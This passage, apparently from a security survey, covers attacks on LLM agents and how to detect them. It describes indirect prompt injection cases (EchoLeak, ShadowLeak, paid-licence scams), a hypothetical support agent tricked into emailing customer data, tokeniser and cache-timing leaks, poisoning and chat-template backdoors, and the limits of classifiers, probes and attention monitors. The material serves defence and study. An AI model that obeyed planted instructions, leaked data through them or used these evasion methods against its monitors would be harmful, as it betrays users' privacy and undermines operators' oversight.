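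### What researchers have found on the web

Most of the field evidence is about payloads that have been found. Finding a payload on a web page shows that someone wrote it, but showing that a model would follow it requires a test, and showing that it did harm requires finding a victim.

Khodayari and colleagues found 12,075 injections in the web archive, on 285 hosts, or about one in 87,000 of those they scanned. Site operators had written 81% of these injections. Results from two other search services brought the total to 15,387. The largest group, 8,894, were meant to disrupt the AI system, typically by making it produce nonsense. Others were meant to protect personal or copyrighted material, expose bots or promote a product.

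Only 13 of the injections tried to extract secrets or system prompts, and 157 contained destructive commands for databases or computers. Both groups are a small share of the total, but they matter most to the shop because they mainly targeted customer-support agents. People would not normally see 87% of all the injections, because the page's styling hid them or they were in places that browsers don't display. Staff who open a suspicious page in a browser will therefore usually find nothing wrong.

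The researchers also tested whether 100 of the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise the pages, supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest for plain text extracted from the page, at 3.9%, and was 1.1% for both HTML and a structured snapshot of the rendered page. Stripping a page down to plain text saves tokens but removes the markup that shows a passage was hidden. Long HTML pages exceeded some models' context windows, and 20% of the HTML runs failed. Snapshots failed in 3.5% of runs, so they are the better choice on these figures.

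In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. A monitor that relies on the model's own warnings should therefore also check what the model did next.

These rates are for models without tools that summarized pages with mostly crude injections. The search depended on known phrases, so it would miss disguised attacks and many in other languages. The finding that 99% of the injections directly override the model's task also partly reflects what the researchers searched for. The archive leaves out pages behind a login and may miss hostile text that a site shows only to AI agents. The study didn't cover email or customer uploads, which are two of the shop's most exposed inputs.

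In April 2026, Google published the results of scanning the same archive with phrase matching, classification by its Gemini model and human review. The scan found pranks, promotion, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a few injections that aimed to steal data or delete files. The data-theft attempts were less sophisticated than attacks in published research. Google reported the 32% rise in malicious injections without giving the starting number, so the figure doesn't show how common they are.

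The security vendor Forcepoint found ten payloads, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. One was meant to make a coding assistant delete files, another to obtain a secret API key, and a third gave full instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment. Forcepoint considers the payment payload ready for use because it is so specific. The exact amount and link are good evidence of intent, but Infosecurity Magazine does not report that any agent made the payment. Google also found a simple file-deletion injection, but considered it unlikely to succeed.

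*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns, found by Zscaler, that pushed fake sites up the search rankings. One site posed as documentation for a software library and contained instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. Zscaler tested its own agent on the site with 26 different models, and four made the payment. The other site impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Two models classified it as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real service, but none did when Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison.

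Four out of 26 models is about 15%, which is not comparable with the 1.6% from the summarisation tests, because Zscaler counted models on which one carefully built site worked, while Khodayari and colleagues counted individual runs across 100 injections. Zscaler's result shows that a live attack can work on some models in a sandbox, but not that anyone lost money. The licence scam is still a useful warning, because a request to buy a key fits into a coding task and $3 may be too little to trigger an approval rule.

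Targeted attacks may succeed much more often than text planted for any crawler that visits. Damianakis and Psounis mention preliminary tests in which an automated attacker knew the user's task and revised its injections against models including GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The attacker succeeded at least once on a high share of tasks, although the two haven't yet published the figures.

### EchoLeak

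The best-documented case of indirect injection in a widely used product is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other office software. The security company Aim Security found the flaw, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025 and published it that June. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reported it as the first known "zero-click" attack on an AI agent, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

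The attack started with one email, which anyone outside the company could send. Copilot answers questions by searching the organisation's data and putting the results into its context, so the email could end up there beside confidential documents. Damianakis and Psounis classify the email's text as instruction manipulation with social engineering, because it presented its instructions as routine steps and used compliance as a pretext. Such an email reads much like ordinary office correspondence. Reddy and Gujral report in *EchoLeak* (2025) that the attack got past both Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a safeguard that removes links.

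United Nations University's *The Silent Threat Lurking in Microsoft 365 Copilot* lists mail, OneDrive files, SharePoint documents and Teams conversations as data Copilot could reach besides the email itself. The injected text caused Copilot to retrieve some of this data and encode it in a web request that the attacker could observe. Copilot used access it legitimately had on the employee's behalf, and no intruder logged in or opened a file, so a log of file permissions would contain nothing unusual.

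EchoLeak could send data out without the user clicking a link, unlike an earlier attack on Copilot. *Trust No AI* (Rehberger, 2024) describes that attack, which used a vulnerability found in February 2024. An email made the assistant collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link, which the user then had to click. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July.

Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, attributes such attacks to a combination of private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Removing any one of the three stops the attack. An office assistant isn't much use without private data, and a company can't stop strangers from emailing it, so the way to send data out is usually the easiest to remove. Amazon fixed a similar flaw in its Q assistant this way, by no longer displaying links. This fix doesn't prevent an email from making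 the assistant give its user a false answer.

Aim demonstrated a working attack on a real product with EchoLeak, but no victims are known. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that Microsoft fixed the vulnerability in its own hosted service and reported no known exploitation against customers. The GCVE (2025) record includes an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, made three days after publication, that lists exploitation as "none". Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, but in both assessments an attacker needed neither an account nor any action by the victim.

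A lack of known victims is reassuring only if the logs would have recorded an attack. In ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool that OpenAI fixed in August 2025, an email contained hidden instructions to find sensitive data in the user's Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing that data. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that because the request came from OpenAI's servers, the theft could be missing from the records of the user's browser and their company's devices. A company that uses a hosted assistant needs to ask the provider which outgoing requests it logs and whether customers can read that log.

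### An indirect injection at the shop

The same chain applies to the support agent. Suppose a stranger adds about 60 hidden tokens to a web page on common kettle faults. They make up less than 1% of the 8,000 tokens in the agent's context. The text looks like part of a returns procedure and lists a mailbox for order details.

| What happens | What the shop's records contain |
|---|---|
| The stranger edits the page | Nothing |
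| A customer asks whether a leaking lid is a known fault | An ordinary question |
| The agent fetches the page | The page's address, and its text if the shop saves it |
| The agent takes the hidden text for the shop's procedure and looks up the order | A normal order lookup |
| The agent emails the customer's name and address to the mailbox | A tool call with an unfamiliar recipient |
| The agent answers the question about the lid | A correct, polite reply |
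| The agent saves a note that order details go to that mailbox | A new note, with the page among its sources |

Only the email is unusual by itself, and even that can be legitimate, since support agents sometimes write to couriers and manufacturers. The recipient's address connects the email to the attack, because it appears in the text of the page but not in the customer's messages or the shop's contact list. The shop can establish this only if it saved the text, since the stranger may have removed the hidden passage before anyone investigates.

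Taking away the agent's email tool might not stop the theft, because the agent could still put a customer's details in the address of a web page it fetches, as happened in ShadowLeak. The shop would then find the evidence in its record of fetched addresses, which few people think of as a record of outgoing data.

The customer has no reason to complain, because the answer about the lid was right. The saved note remains after the conversation ends, so if the shop blocks the page but leaves the note, the agent may still send the next customer's details to the same mailbox. The shop has to delete the note, find every other conversation in which the agent fetched that page, and check what the agent sent and saved afterwards.

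## Tracing attacks through the tokeniser, the cache and the serving software

An investigator at the shop could find the hidden mailbox instruction by reading the saved text of the web page. Reading the conversation doesn't help when an attack exploits how software turns text into tokens, exploits computing resources that customers share, or alters the model's files. Investigators then need other records, such as token counts, timings and file fingerprints.

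### Text that people and models read differently

Unicode, the standard that assigns every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. If a customer puts one in the middle of "refund", staff still see "refund", but a filter that searches for those six letters finds no match. The tokeniser converts the invisible character like any other, and the model can often still work out the word. Whole passages can also be written in invisible characters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang report that changing a message's script or word boundaries can also get it past a safety classifier with its meaning intact.

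It is safer to remove only the invisible characters that have no ordinary use, from both the filter's and the model's copies of a message, and to measure what remains. Deleting all invisible characters would damage legitimate messages to a shop with customers in forty countries, because Persian and several Indian scripts need some of them for correct spelling, as do many emoji. If the shop cleans only the filter's copy, the filter and the model again process different texts. A message that displays 40 characters but produces 600 tokens should be examined more closely. To detect such messages, the shop has to log the original bytes and the token count, because a cleaned transcript no longer contains the evidence.

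The same ratio helps detect unusual encodings, since scrambled text usually breaks into more tokens per character than ordinary prose. Some rare languages do too, so the shop should compare a message with others in the same language.

Rare tokens cause stranger errors because they appear too seldom in the training data for the model to learn what they mean. Li and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "TheNitrome" and got an answer about curry. With a space after "The", the model correctly described a game studio. Such tokens look more likely to cause unpredictable mistakes than to let an attacker control an agent, but they could also make a monitor built on a language model misread a passage. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can ask it to repeat each vocabulary entry, record the failures and search the logs for those token numbers.

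Images can bypass the text tokeniser. In many models that accept images, software cuts the picture into small squares, and a separate network turns them into vectors that join the sequence beside the vectors for words. These vectors need not match any vocabulary entry, so a text filter has nothing to search. Someone with the network's weights can calculate small pixel changes that push the vectors in a chosen direction, while a photo of a kettle looks the same to a shop's staff. Such changes tend to work less well if the attacker lacks the model's weights. Software also often shrinks large images, which can make text legible that was invisible at full size. The shop should save both the upload and the resized version that the model received. Even then, nobody can tell by looking what altered pixels do to the model, so the first visible sign may be an odd tool call.

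A badly configured tokeniser can also let customers write real role markers. If a customer types the characters of a marker, the tokeniser should turn them into several ordinary tokens. If the software lets it recognise special tokens in user text, the same characters become the single token that opens a new message, and the customer can start a turn in any role. Counting the opening markers exposes this error. A context with nine messages and the opening of the model's reply should contain ten, so an eleventh must have come from someone's text. Counting them requires the exact token sequence, which only the provider has for a rented model.

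Even with correct settings, an attacker can imitate role markers in ordinary text, and the operator can use the wrong format. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that if the deployed format differs from the training format, a model may comply with requests it would normally refuse. An operator that runs its own model should therefore compare the two formats before launch.

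### Guessing another customer's prompt from response times

Serving software starts replying sooner when it can reuse a stored prefix. Anyone who shares the cache can therefore send a guess and learn from how quickly the reply starts whether somebody else recently sent the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces the leak to software that looks up stored prefixes by their tokens alone, regardless of account.

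The attacker has to guess the text exactly from the start up to some point. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that providers keep such blocks for between about five minutes and 24 hours. Within that time, an attacker may rebuild a prompt by trying likely continuations one after another. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (Abu Bakar, 2026) summarises earlier attacks of this kind, including EarlyBird, which recognised 99% of cached prompts with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, and InputSnatch, which recovered the exact text in 62% of its medical cases.

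Other traffic makes the timing noisier. Abu Bakar ran tests on a vLLM server while real users were on it. The cached version of a prompt was faster than the uncached one in 79% of pairs. When he added two clients that sent requests continuously, the figure fell to 63%, where chance would give 50%. A majority vote over nine independent tries would raise 63% to about 80%. But the tries in a real attack aren't independent, because the first one puts the guessed text into the cache and later ones may detect the attacker's own copy.

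Sun and Xiao found a signal that is more reliable under load. The engine works in steps, each with a fixed budget of tokens. When a request's text is already in the cache, the request uses less of the budget, and every request queued behind it moves forward. The attacker sends a quick burst of many tiny requests with the guess in the middle, then counts how many steps the tiny requests take. On one vLLM server that replayed recorded traffic at up to half its capacity, a single guess of 256 tokens or more gave the attacker an advantage of at least 0.98, measured as the rate of correct "cached" answers minus the rate of false ones.

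The main condition is that nobody else's request arrives during the burst. If other requests arrive at random, at an average of λ per second, the chance that a window of w seconds stays clear is

$$e^{-\lambda w}$$

For a text of 1,024 tokens, Sun and Xiao describe a burst of 51 requests with a window of about 98 milliseconds. If other users send 2.27 requests a second, no other request arrives during the window about 80% of the time. A service that spreads traffic over many servers is harder to attack, because a guess tests only the cache of the server it reaches. Delaying the fast reply helps little, because the requests behind it still move forward. On an idle server, random delays had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to cut the attacker's advantage to 0.1.

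Commercial providers generally keep a separate cache for each account, which stops the leak between accounts. But all the shop's customers share the shop's account, and their conversations open with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions. One customer could type the likely opening of another's message and time the reply. Customers can't time replies precisely through the chat window or send bursts of tiny requests, so they pose less risk than someone with direct access to the model.

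The shop can ask its provider for a cache key per customer. In vLLM, an operator can add a secret value, called a salt, to the key of the first block. The server must then compute the shop's 2,000 tokens again for each customer. *Governing the KV Cache* proposes a variant called boundary salting and reports that it can keep some reuse across accounts. Reusing the shop's own instructions is a reasonable compromise, since a fast reply then reveals only that someone has recently used the shop.

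The best way to check whether accounts share a cache is to send a unique text from one account, send it again from another, and compare the reply times and any cached-token counts in the usage records. If those counts include other people's cached text, an attacker doesn't need to time the replies. In daily operation, the provider should log how many cached tokens each request reused and which account first stored them. On Abu Bakar's server, 41% of the tokens looked up were already in the cache, but a server-wide total like this can't show who reused whose text. Bursts of requests with one-token replies are another sign of an attack, though Sun and Xiao point out that legitimate classification jobs can look the same.

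### Inferring a topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words of a streamed reply but preserves the size of each piece, apart from a small constant. An eavesdropper on the same Wi-Fi network, at an internet provider or in a government agency can record those sizes and the time between pieces without an account on the service.

McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tested whether encrypted traffic reveals the topic of a conversation. They wrote 100 versions of one question, whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to 28 models, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers on the encrypted traffic, keeping 20 versions of the target question for testing. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% when a classifier ranks every target conversation above every other one. The best classifier scored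 above 97% for 17 of the models, 82–84% for Google's models and 71–78% for Amazon's, compared with about 50% for random guessing.

A more alarming figure comes from a projection to a network with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one on the target topic. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or estimate that an eavesdropper could find 5–20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The test data are too small to establish this. The published percentages fit a test set of about 2,340 ordinary conversations, in which one false alarm would correspond to about 4.3 per 10,000. At 20% recall, that single error would cut precision, the share of flagged conversations that are truly on the topic, from 100% to

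$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 4.3} \approx 4\%$$

Microsoft's own account of the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), also warns that the estimates depend on limited data. The results are good evidence that encrypted traffic reveals something about the topic, but much weaker evidence that mass surveillance would produce few false alarms.

The researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI deployed fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other providers declined or never replied. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text of varying length to each piece of the reply, and Mistral does something similar. On one Microsoft-hosted model, this lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Microsoft no longer considers the attack a practical risk. A drop of less than five points doesn't establish that, though it may be true for rare topics. Sending tokens in groups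 of five or injecting dummy packets had similarly modest effects on the most resistant model, although grouping worked much better on most others.

iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack. An eavesdropper who only listens leaves nothing in the shop's logs, however, so real use would be hard to notice. The shop can instead record its own encrypted traffic during test conversations and run the researchers' published code on it. Sending each reply in one piece would remove most of the pattern, and would also let a monitor check the reply before the customer reads it.

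### Requests that use up memory, time or money

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list very long contexts, expensive tool loops and "denial-of-wallet" attacks as threats to a service's availability. A denial-of-wallet attack runs up the operator's bill even if the service stays online.

Long contexts are costly because the key-value cache grows with every token. Take a large model with 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values (its key-value heads). Each vector has 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. Counting one key and one value, the cache needs

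$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes per token}$$

The shop's usual 8,000 tokens take 2.6 GB, and a context of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 GB. Suppose 100 ordinary requests and five long ones arrive in the same minute:

| | 100 ordinary requests | 5 long requests |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | 8,000 | 100,000 |
| Total tokens | 800,000 | 500,000 |
| Cache if all run at once | 262 GB | 164 GB |
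| Attention scores per head | 6.4 billion | 50 billion |

The five long requests are fewer than 5% of the total, but they take nearly 40% of the memory and require about eight times as many attention scores as all the others combined. An alarm set at 50 requests a minute would go off for the ordinary customers but miss the long requests if they arrived alone. Long requests can also push other people's stored prefixes out of memory, which delays the start of everyone's replies.

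An agent can multiply the resources that a single message uses. Suppose one question leads to 50 tool calls, and each result adds 2,000 tokens. The model runs 51 times, on a context that grows from 8,000 to 108,000 tokens, and processes 2.96 million input tokens in total, but the chat log contains only one question and one answer. Caching saves much of the computation, but the tokens still occupy memory and usually still cost money.

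For each user message, the shop should therefore log the total input, output and cached tokens, the number of model runs and tool calls, and the cost. The provider should add computing time and peak cache memory. Both can set limits in these units. The shop should also record which outside text was in the context, because a hostile web page can start an expensive loop during an honest customer's visit. Without that record, the customer's account would appear to be the source of the attack.

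### Poisoned training data and altered weights

An attacker can also influence a model before deployment. In data poisoning, the attacker plants documents in the training data. These documents can create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document combined ordinary text, a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model,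 the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. Attackers may therefore not need to control more text as training sets grow.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, though, and *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the result doesn't prove that 250 documents could make a frontier model steal data. Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

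In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text for models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each model into an agent that runs commands on a computer. Many of the planted documents looked like ordinary technical notes and stated that a certain kind of file path called for a command that downloads and runs a script. After the clean training, the largest model produced that command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of requests that contained such a path. This measure is generous, because a model with an 8% chance of producing the command on each independent try would score about the same. When the trigger was a rare string instead of a file path, the figure was 10.5%.

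The attack also needed far more than 250 documents. The 0.1% rate corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents, and with 2,500 the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests in a single training run. Together, the two experiments show that backdoors can require few documents and that they can survive clean training, but neither experiment shows both properties in a backdoor that reliably triggers a harmful action.

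Ordinary testing would not have found the backdoor, because the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks and the clean one averaged 58.3%. Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run. A useful log therefore records every command the agent requests and every outside address it contacts, along with the context at that moment, which may include the trigger.

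Someone can alter a model after its release by changing the weights or supplying a malicious adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes the model's behaviour. A tampered tokeniser could turn familiar words into the wrong token numbers. An operator that hosts its own model should compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each file every time the server loads it, record the result and compare it with the publisher's fingerprint. This reveals changes made after publication but not poisoning already in the original weights. To check the tokeniser in use, the operator can run a fixed list of sentences through it and compare the token numbers with a saved set.

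### Flaws in serving software and altered templates

A malicious model file can compromise the server that loads it. Chat templates in model files are small programs, and llama-cpp-python, a package for running models, once executed them without a sandbox, so a malicious template could run any code on the machine. The maintainers fixed this flaw, CVE-2024-34359, in 2024. Operators can use an inventory of software versions to find servers that still have such a flaw, and can check logs of new processes and outgoing connections for signs that someone has exploited it. One such sign is a model server starting a command shell, which it normally has little reason to do.

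The fix doesn't stop a template from adding instructions to the prompt. Fogel and colleagues changed fewer than ten lines in the templates of 18 models and didn't change the weights. When a trigger phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted hidden text ahead of the operator's own instructions. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. In one set of agent tests, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with gpt-oss-20b, 61% with a Mistral model and 19% with Qwen3-8B. It almost never succeeded without the trigger. A filter on messages or web pages can't catch the hidden text, because the template adds it.

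The researchers uploaded several altered models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's security scans raised no warning, because they look for malware and unsafe file formats, while a template contains ordinary text and logic. Comparing the altered template with the developer's official one would expose the change, but Fogel and colleagues consider this impractical on a large scale because many organisations customise their templates for good reasons. This objection matters less for a single operator, which can have someone review the differences once and then reject any version with a different fingerprint.

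The operator can also build the prompt for each real conversation twice, once with the deployed template and once with the approved copy, and compare the two token sequences. This takes little computing power because the model doesn't have to run. The check uses real conversations because a set of test prompts will probably never contain the trigger. The shop can't do this for its rented model, since the provider applies the template, but it can ask which fingerprints the provider checks and how often.

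## Choosing monitors that read text, reasoning and hidden states

Every attack leaves evidence at some observation points but not others, so a team should decide where to monitor before choosing what kind of monitor to use. For example, comparing file fingerprints can expose an altered template, but not a customer who persuades the shop's agent to give an oversized refund.

In the table below, "yes" means that the attack or its direct effect is visible to a monitor at that point. "Partly" means that the visible signs may also have an innocent explanation, and "no" means that usually nothing unusual is visible. The input is the user's new message, and the assembled context is everything the model reads. Server records include token counts, timings, file fingerprints and stored copies of earlier replies.

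| Attack route | Input | Assembled context | Hidden states | Chain of thought | Output | Actions | Server records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| Direct injection | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Pressure over many turns | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Fabricated earlier turns | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
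| Indirect injection in a page, email or file | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No |
| Manipulated tool description | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hostile saved note or stored document | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Altered chat template | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Backdoor in the weights | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
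| Guessing cached prompts from timing | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Requests that exhaust resources | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Agent exceeding its scope, with no attacker | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |

A monitor that reads only the user's input misses every attack that arrives through a web page, a tool or a file. A monitor that reads the assembled context has access to the planted text, but can't show whether the model will obey it. The model's actions show the effect of most attacks, though often too late to prevent it. Hidden states and reasoning give only indirect signs of an attack, and mainly help distinguish an attack that is working from one the model is ignoring.

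### Classifiers that read text

A text classifier scores how likely a passage is to be an attack. Many classifiers are small transformers, which tokenise the passage, compute hidden states and reduce the last layer's output to a number between 0 and 1. Simpler ones only count words or fragments of words. The operator sets a threshold, and the software blocks or reports any passage that scores above it.

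Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, compared classifiers based on word counts, classifiers based on meaning, and transformers, using data similar to their training data and several unfamiliar datasets. Transformers did best overall, but no classifier was best in every case, and a simple word-based model stayed competitive on a test built around harmless prompts that resemble attacks. Akinrele and Gowda also built a score from visible signs of an attack, such as text that imitates a system prompt or tries to redefine the model's role. Adding this score improved results slightly in some settings. It also lets a reviewer see why the software flagged a message, whereas a transformer gives only a single number.

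They also warn that a monitor can have a good ranking score and still be useless. Suppose a classifier scores every attack above 95% of harmless messages but below the other 5%. Its AUROC, the chance that a random attack outscores a random harmless message, is 0.95. If the shop can tolerate alarms on only 1% of harmless messages, the threshold has to be higher than every attack's score, so the classifier catches none. An operator should therefore ask a vendor for recall at the false-positive rate the operator can tolerate.

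Those few high-scoring harmless messages are often predictable. Akinrele and Gowda cite earlier work in which classifiers flagged harmless prompts for containing words such as "ignore" or "system". A customer who writes "please ignore my last message, I found the receipt" could set off such a classifier, so the shop should test classifiers on its own support chats.

A classifier can read the prompt, the reply or both. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) explain why Anthropic switched to an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. The older system checked them separately, so it could miss harm that only the combination reveals. The exchange classifier scores the prompt first. As the model writes its reply, the classifier scores each new batch of tokens in the context of the conversation so far, and it can stop the reply partway through.

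This uses about 50% more computation than the older pair. To reduce the computation, Anthropic put a smaller classifier in front, which read all the traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there triggers only a second check. Together with more efficient models and software, this cut computation to less than a fifth of what the single exchange classifier used.

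### Activation probes

An activation probe is cheaper still, because it reads hidden states that the model has to compute anyway. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* joins the hidden states from every layer at token t into one long vector $\psi_t$. It multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}$$

Here W holds the weights, b is a learned constant and $p_t$ is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that computing $p_t$ takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

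A probe that responds to each token's score separately will sometimes respond to a meaningless spike, so Anthropic averaged the scores $z_t$ over 16 tokens in training. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4. This gives an estimated probability of harm of 20%, compared with more than 99.9% for the spike alone. In use, a running average also smooths the scores and needs less memory.

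Training has a second difficulty. The label describes the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with a hundred innocent tokens. Ordinary training would penalise the probe for scoring those tokens as harmless. Anthropic therefore weights the error at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s} e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score and τ controls how sharply the weights differ. With τ = 1 and just two positions scoring −2 and 2, the second gets 98% of the weight. The probe can stay calm during the innocent opening at almost no cost, while a confident alarm in a harmless exchange still brings a heavy penalty.

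The probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks in about 7,000 recorded exchanges where people had tried to extract weapons information. That nearly matched a much more expensive monitor, a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone, because they tended to make different mistakes. Their scores were less closely correlated than those of two separate text classifiers. Two monitors that each miss 20% of attacks together miss 4% if their mistakes are independent, but still miss 20% if they miss the same attacks.

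In Anthropic's final system, the probe scores all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to the Haiku classifier. The system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse. Anthropic ran it on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system would have refused 0.05%.

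Anthropic also asked people to attack each version by finding one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the harmful detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the oldest | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
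|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 28% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the security gain is harder to judge because so few vulnerabilities were found. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Attempts also aren't independent, since one skilled person may make thousands. No participant found a strategy that got answers to all eight questions from the final system. But experts outside the programme found such strategies against the third system in the table, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

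Google DeepMind has also deployed probes. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes meant to detect help with cyberattacks. Existing designs that worked on short inputs failed on long ones. New designs handled long inputs, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as multi-turn conversations. Pairing a probe with a language model that answers a written question about the traffic gave the best accuracy for the money. This matches Anthropic's finding, although the two companies were looking for different harms.

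A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. One for weapons or cyberattacks can't be expected to react when a web page tells the shop's agent to email a customer's address to a stranger.

### Detectors based on attention

To obey an instruction on a web page, a model has to draw information from that page when it produces its reply. *Attention Tracker* (2024) turns this into a detector by measuring how much attention goes to the user's task and how much to the outside data. For one attention head, the focus score is

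$$FS = \frac{A(I)}{A(I)+A(D)}$$

A(I) is the total attention weight from the prompt's last token to the instruction, and A(D) is the weight from that token to the data. A low score suggests that the data has drawn attention away from the task.

Only some heads show this effect, so the method first uses artificial examples with and without a simple injection to select those heads. It keeps a head if its average focus score on normal examples, minus four standard deviations, is higher than its average on attacks plus four standard deviations. A head with averages of 0.8 and 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups would pass, since 0.6 is more than 0.5. In use, the detector averages the focus scores of the selected heads and raises an alarm if the result falls below a threshold.

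The original work claimed that heads chosen this way would work on any kind of data. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested this claim on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which agents read outside data through tools. For most of the five model families they tried, detection was close to chance. Kawasaki and Lee attribute this to the long, structured tool results.

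A long tool result can lower the score even when it is harmless. If a head spreads its attention evenly over a 100-token task and a 100-token web page, the score is 0.5. If a harmless 2,000-token tool result replaces the web page, the score drops to about 0.05. A monitor whose threshold was set on short examples would flag that result as an attack.

Kawasaki and Lee replaced the plain average with a trained classifier that gives more weight to the heads that best separate attacks from normal data. The classifier improved detection on several tests, but still performed poorly on AgentDojo unless they trained it on similar data. This result is a reason for caution when moving a detector to a new setting, but it is a weak estimate of how well one would perform there, because they used only 51 AgentDojo cases and small models from 2024.

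### Detecting attacks that succeed

Internal detectors with the same overall accuracy can catch quite different attacks. Gupta and Tembey tested the role probes, which measure how much an injection resembles text from a trusted role, and four other detectors on the same 2,000 injections per model. They calculated AUROC separately for attacks that the model followed and those it didn't.

| Detector | What it reads | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
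|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Attention to the task and the data | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Exposure probe | Hidden states before the reply | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PIShield | Hidden state at the last token of the prompt | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| J-lens probe | Words that the hidden states make likely | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

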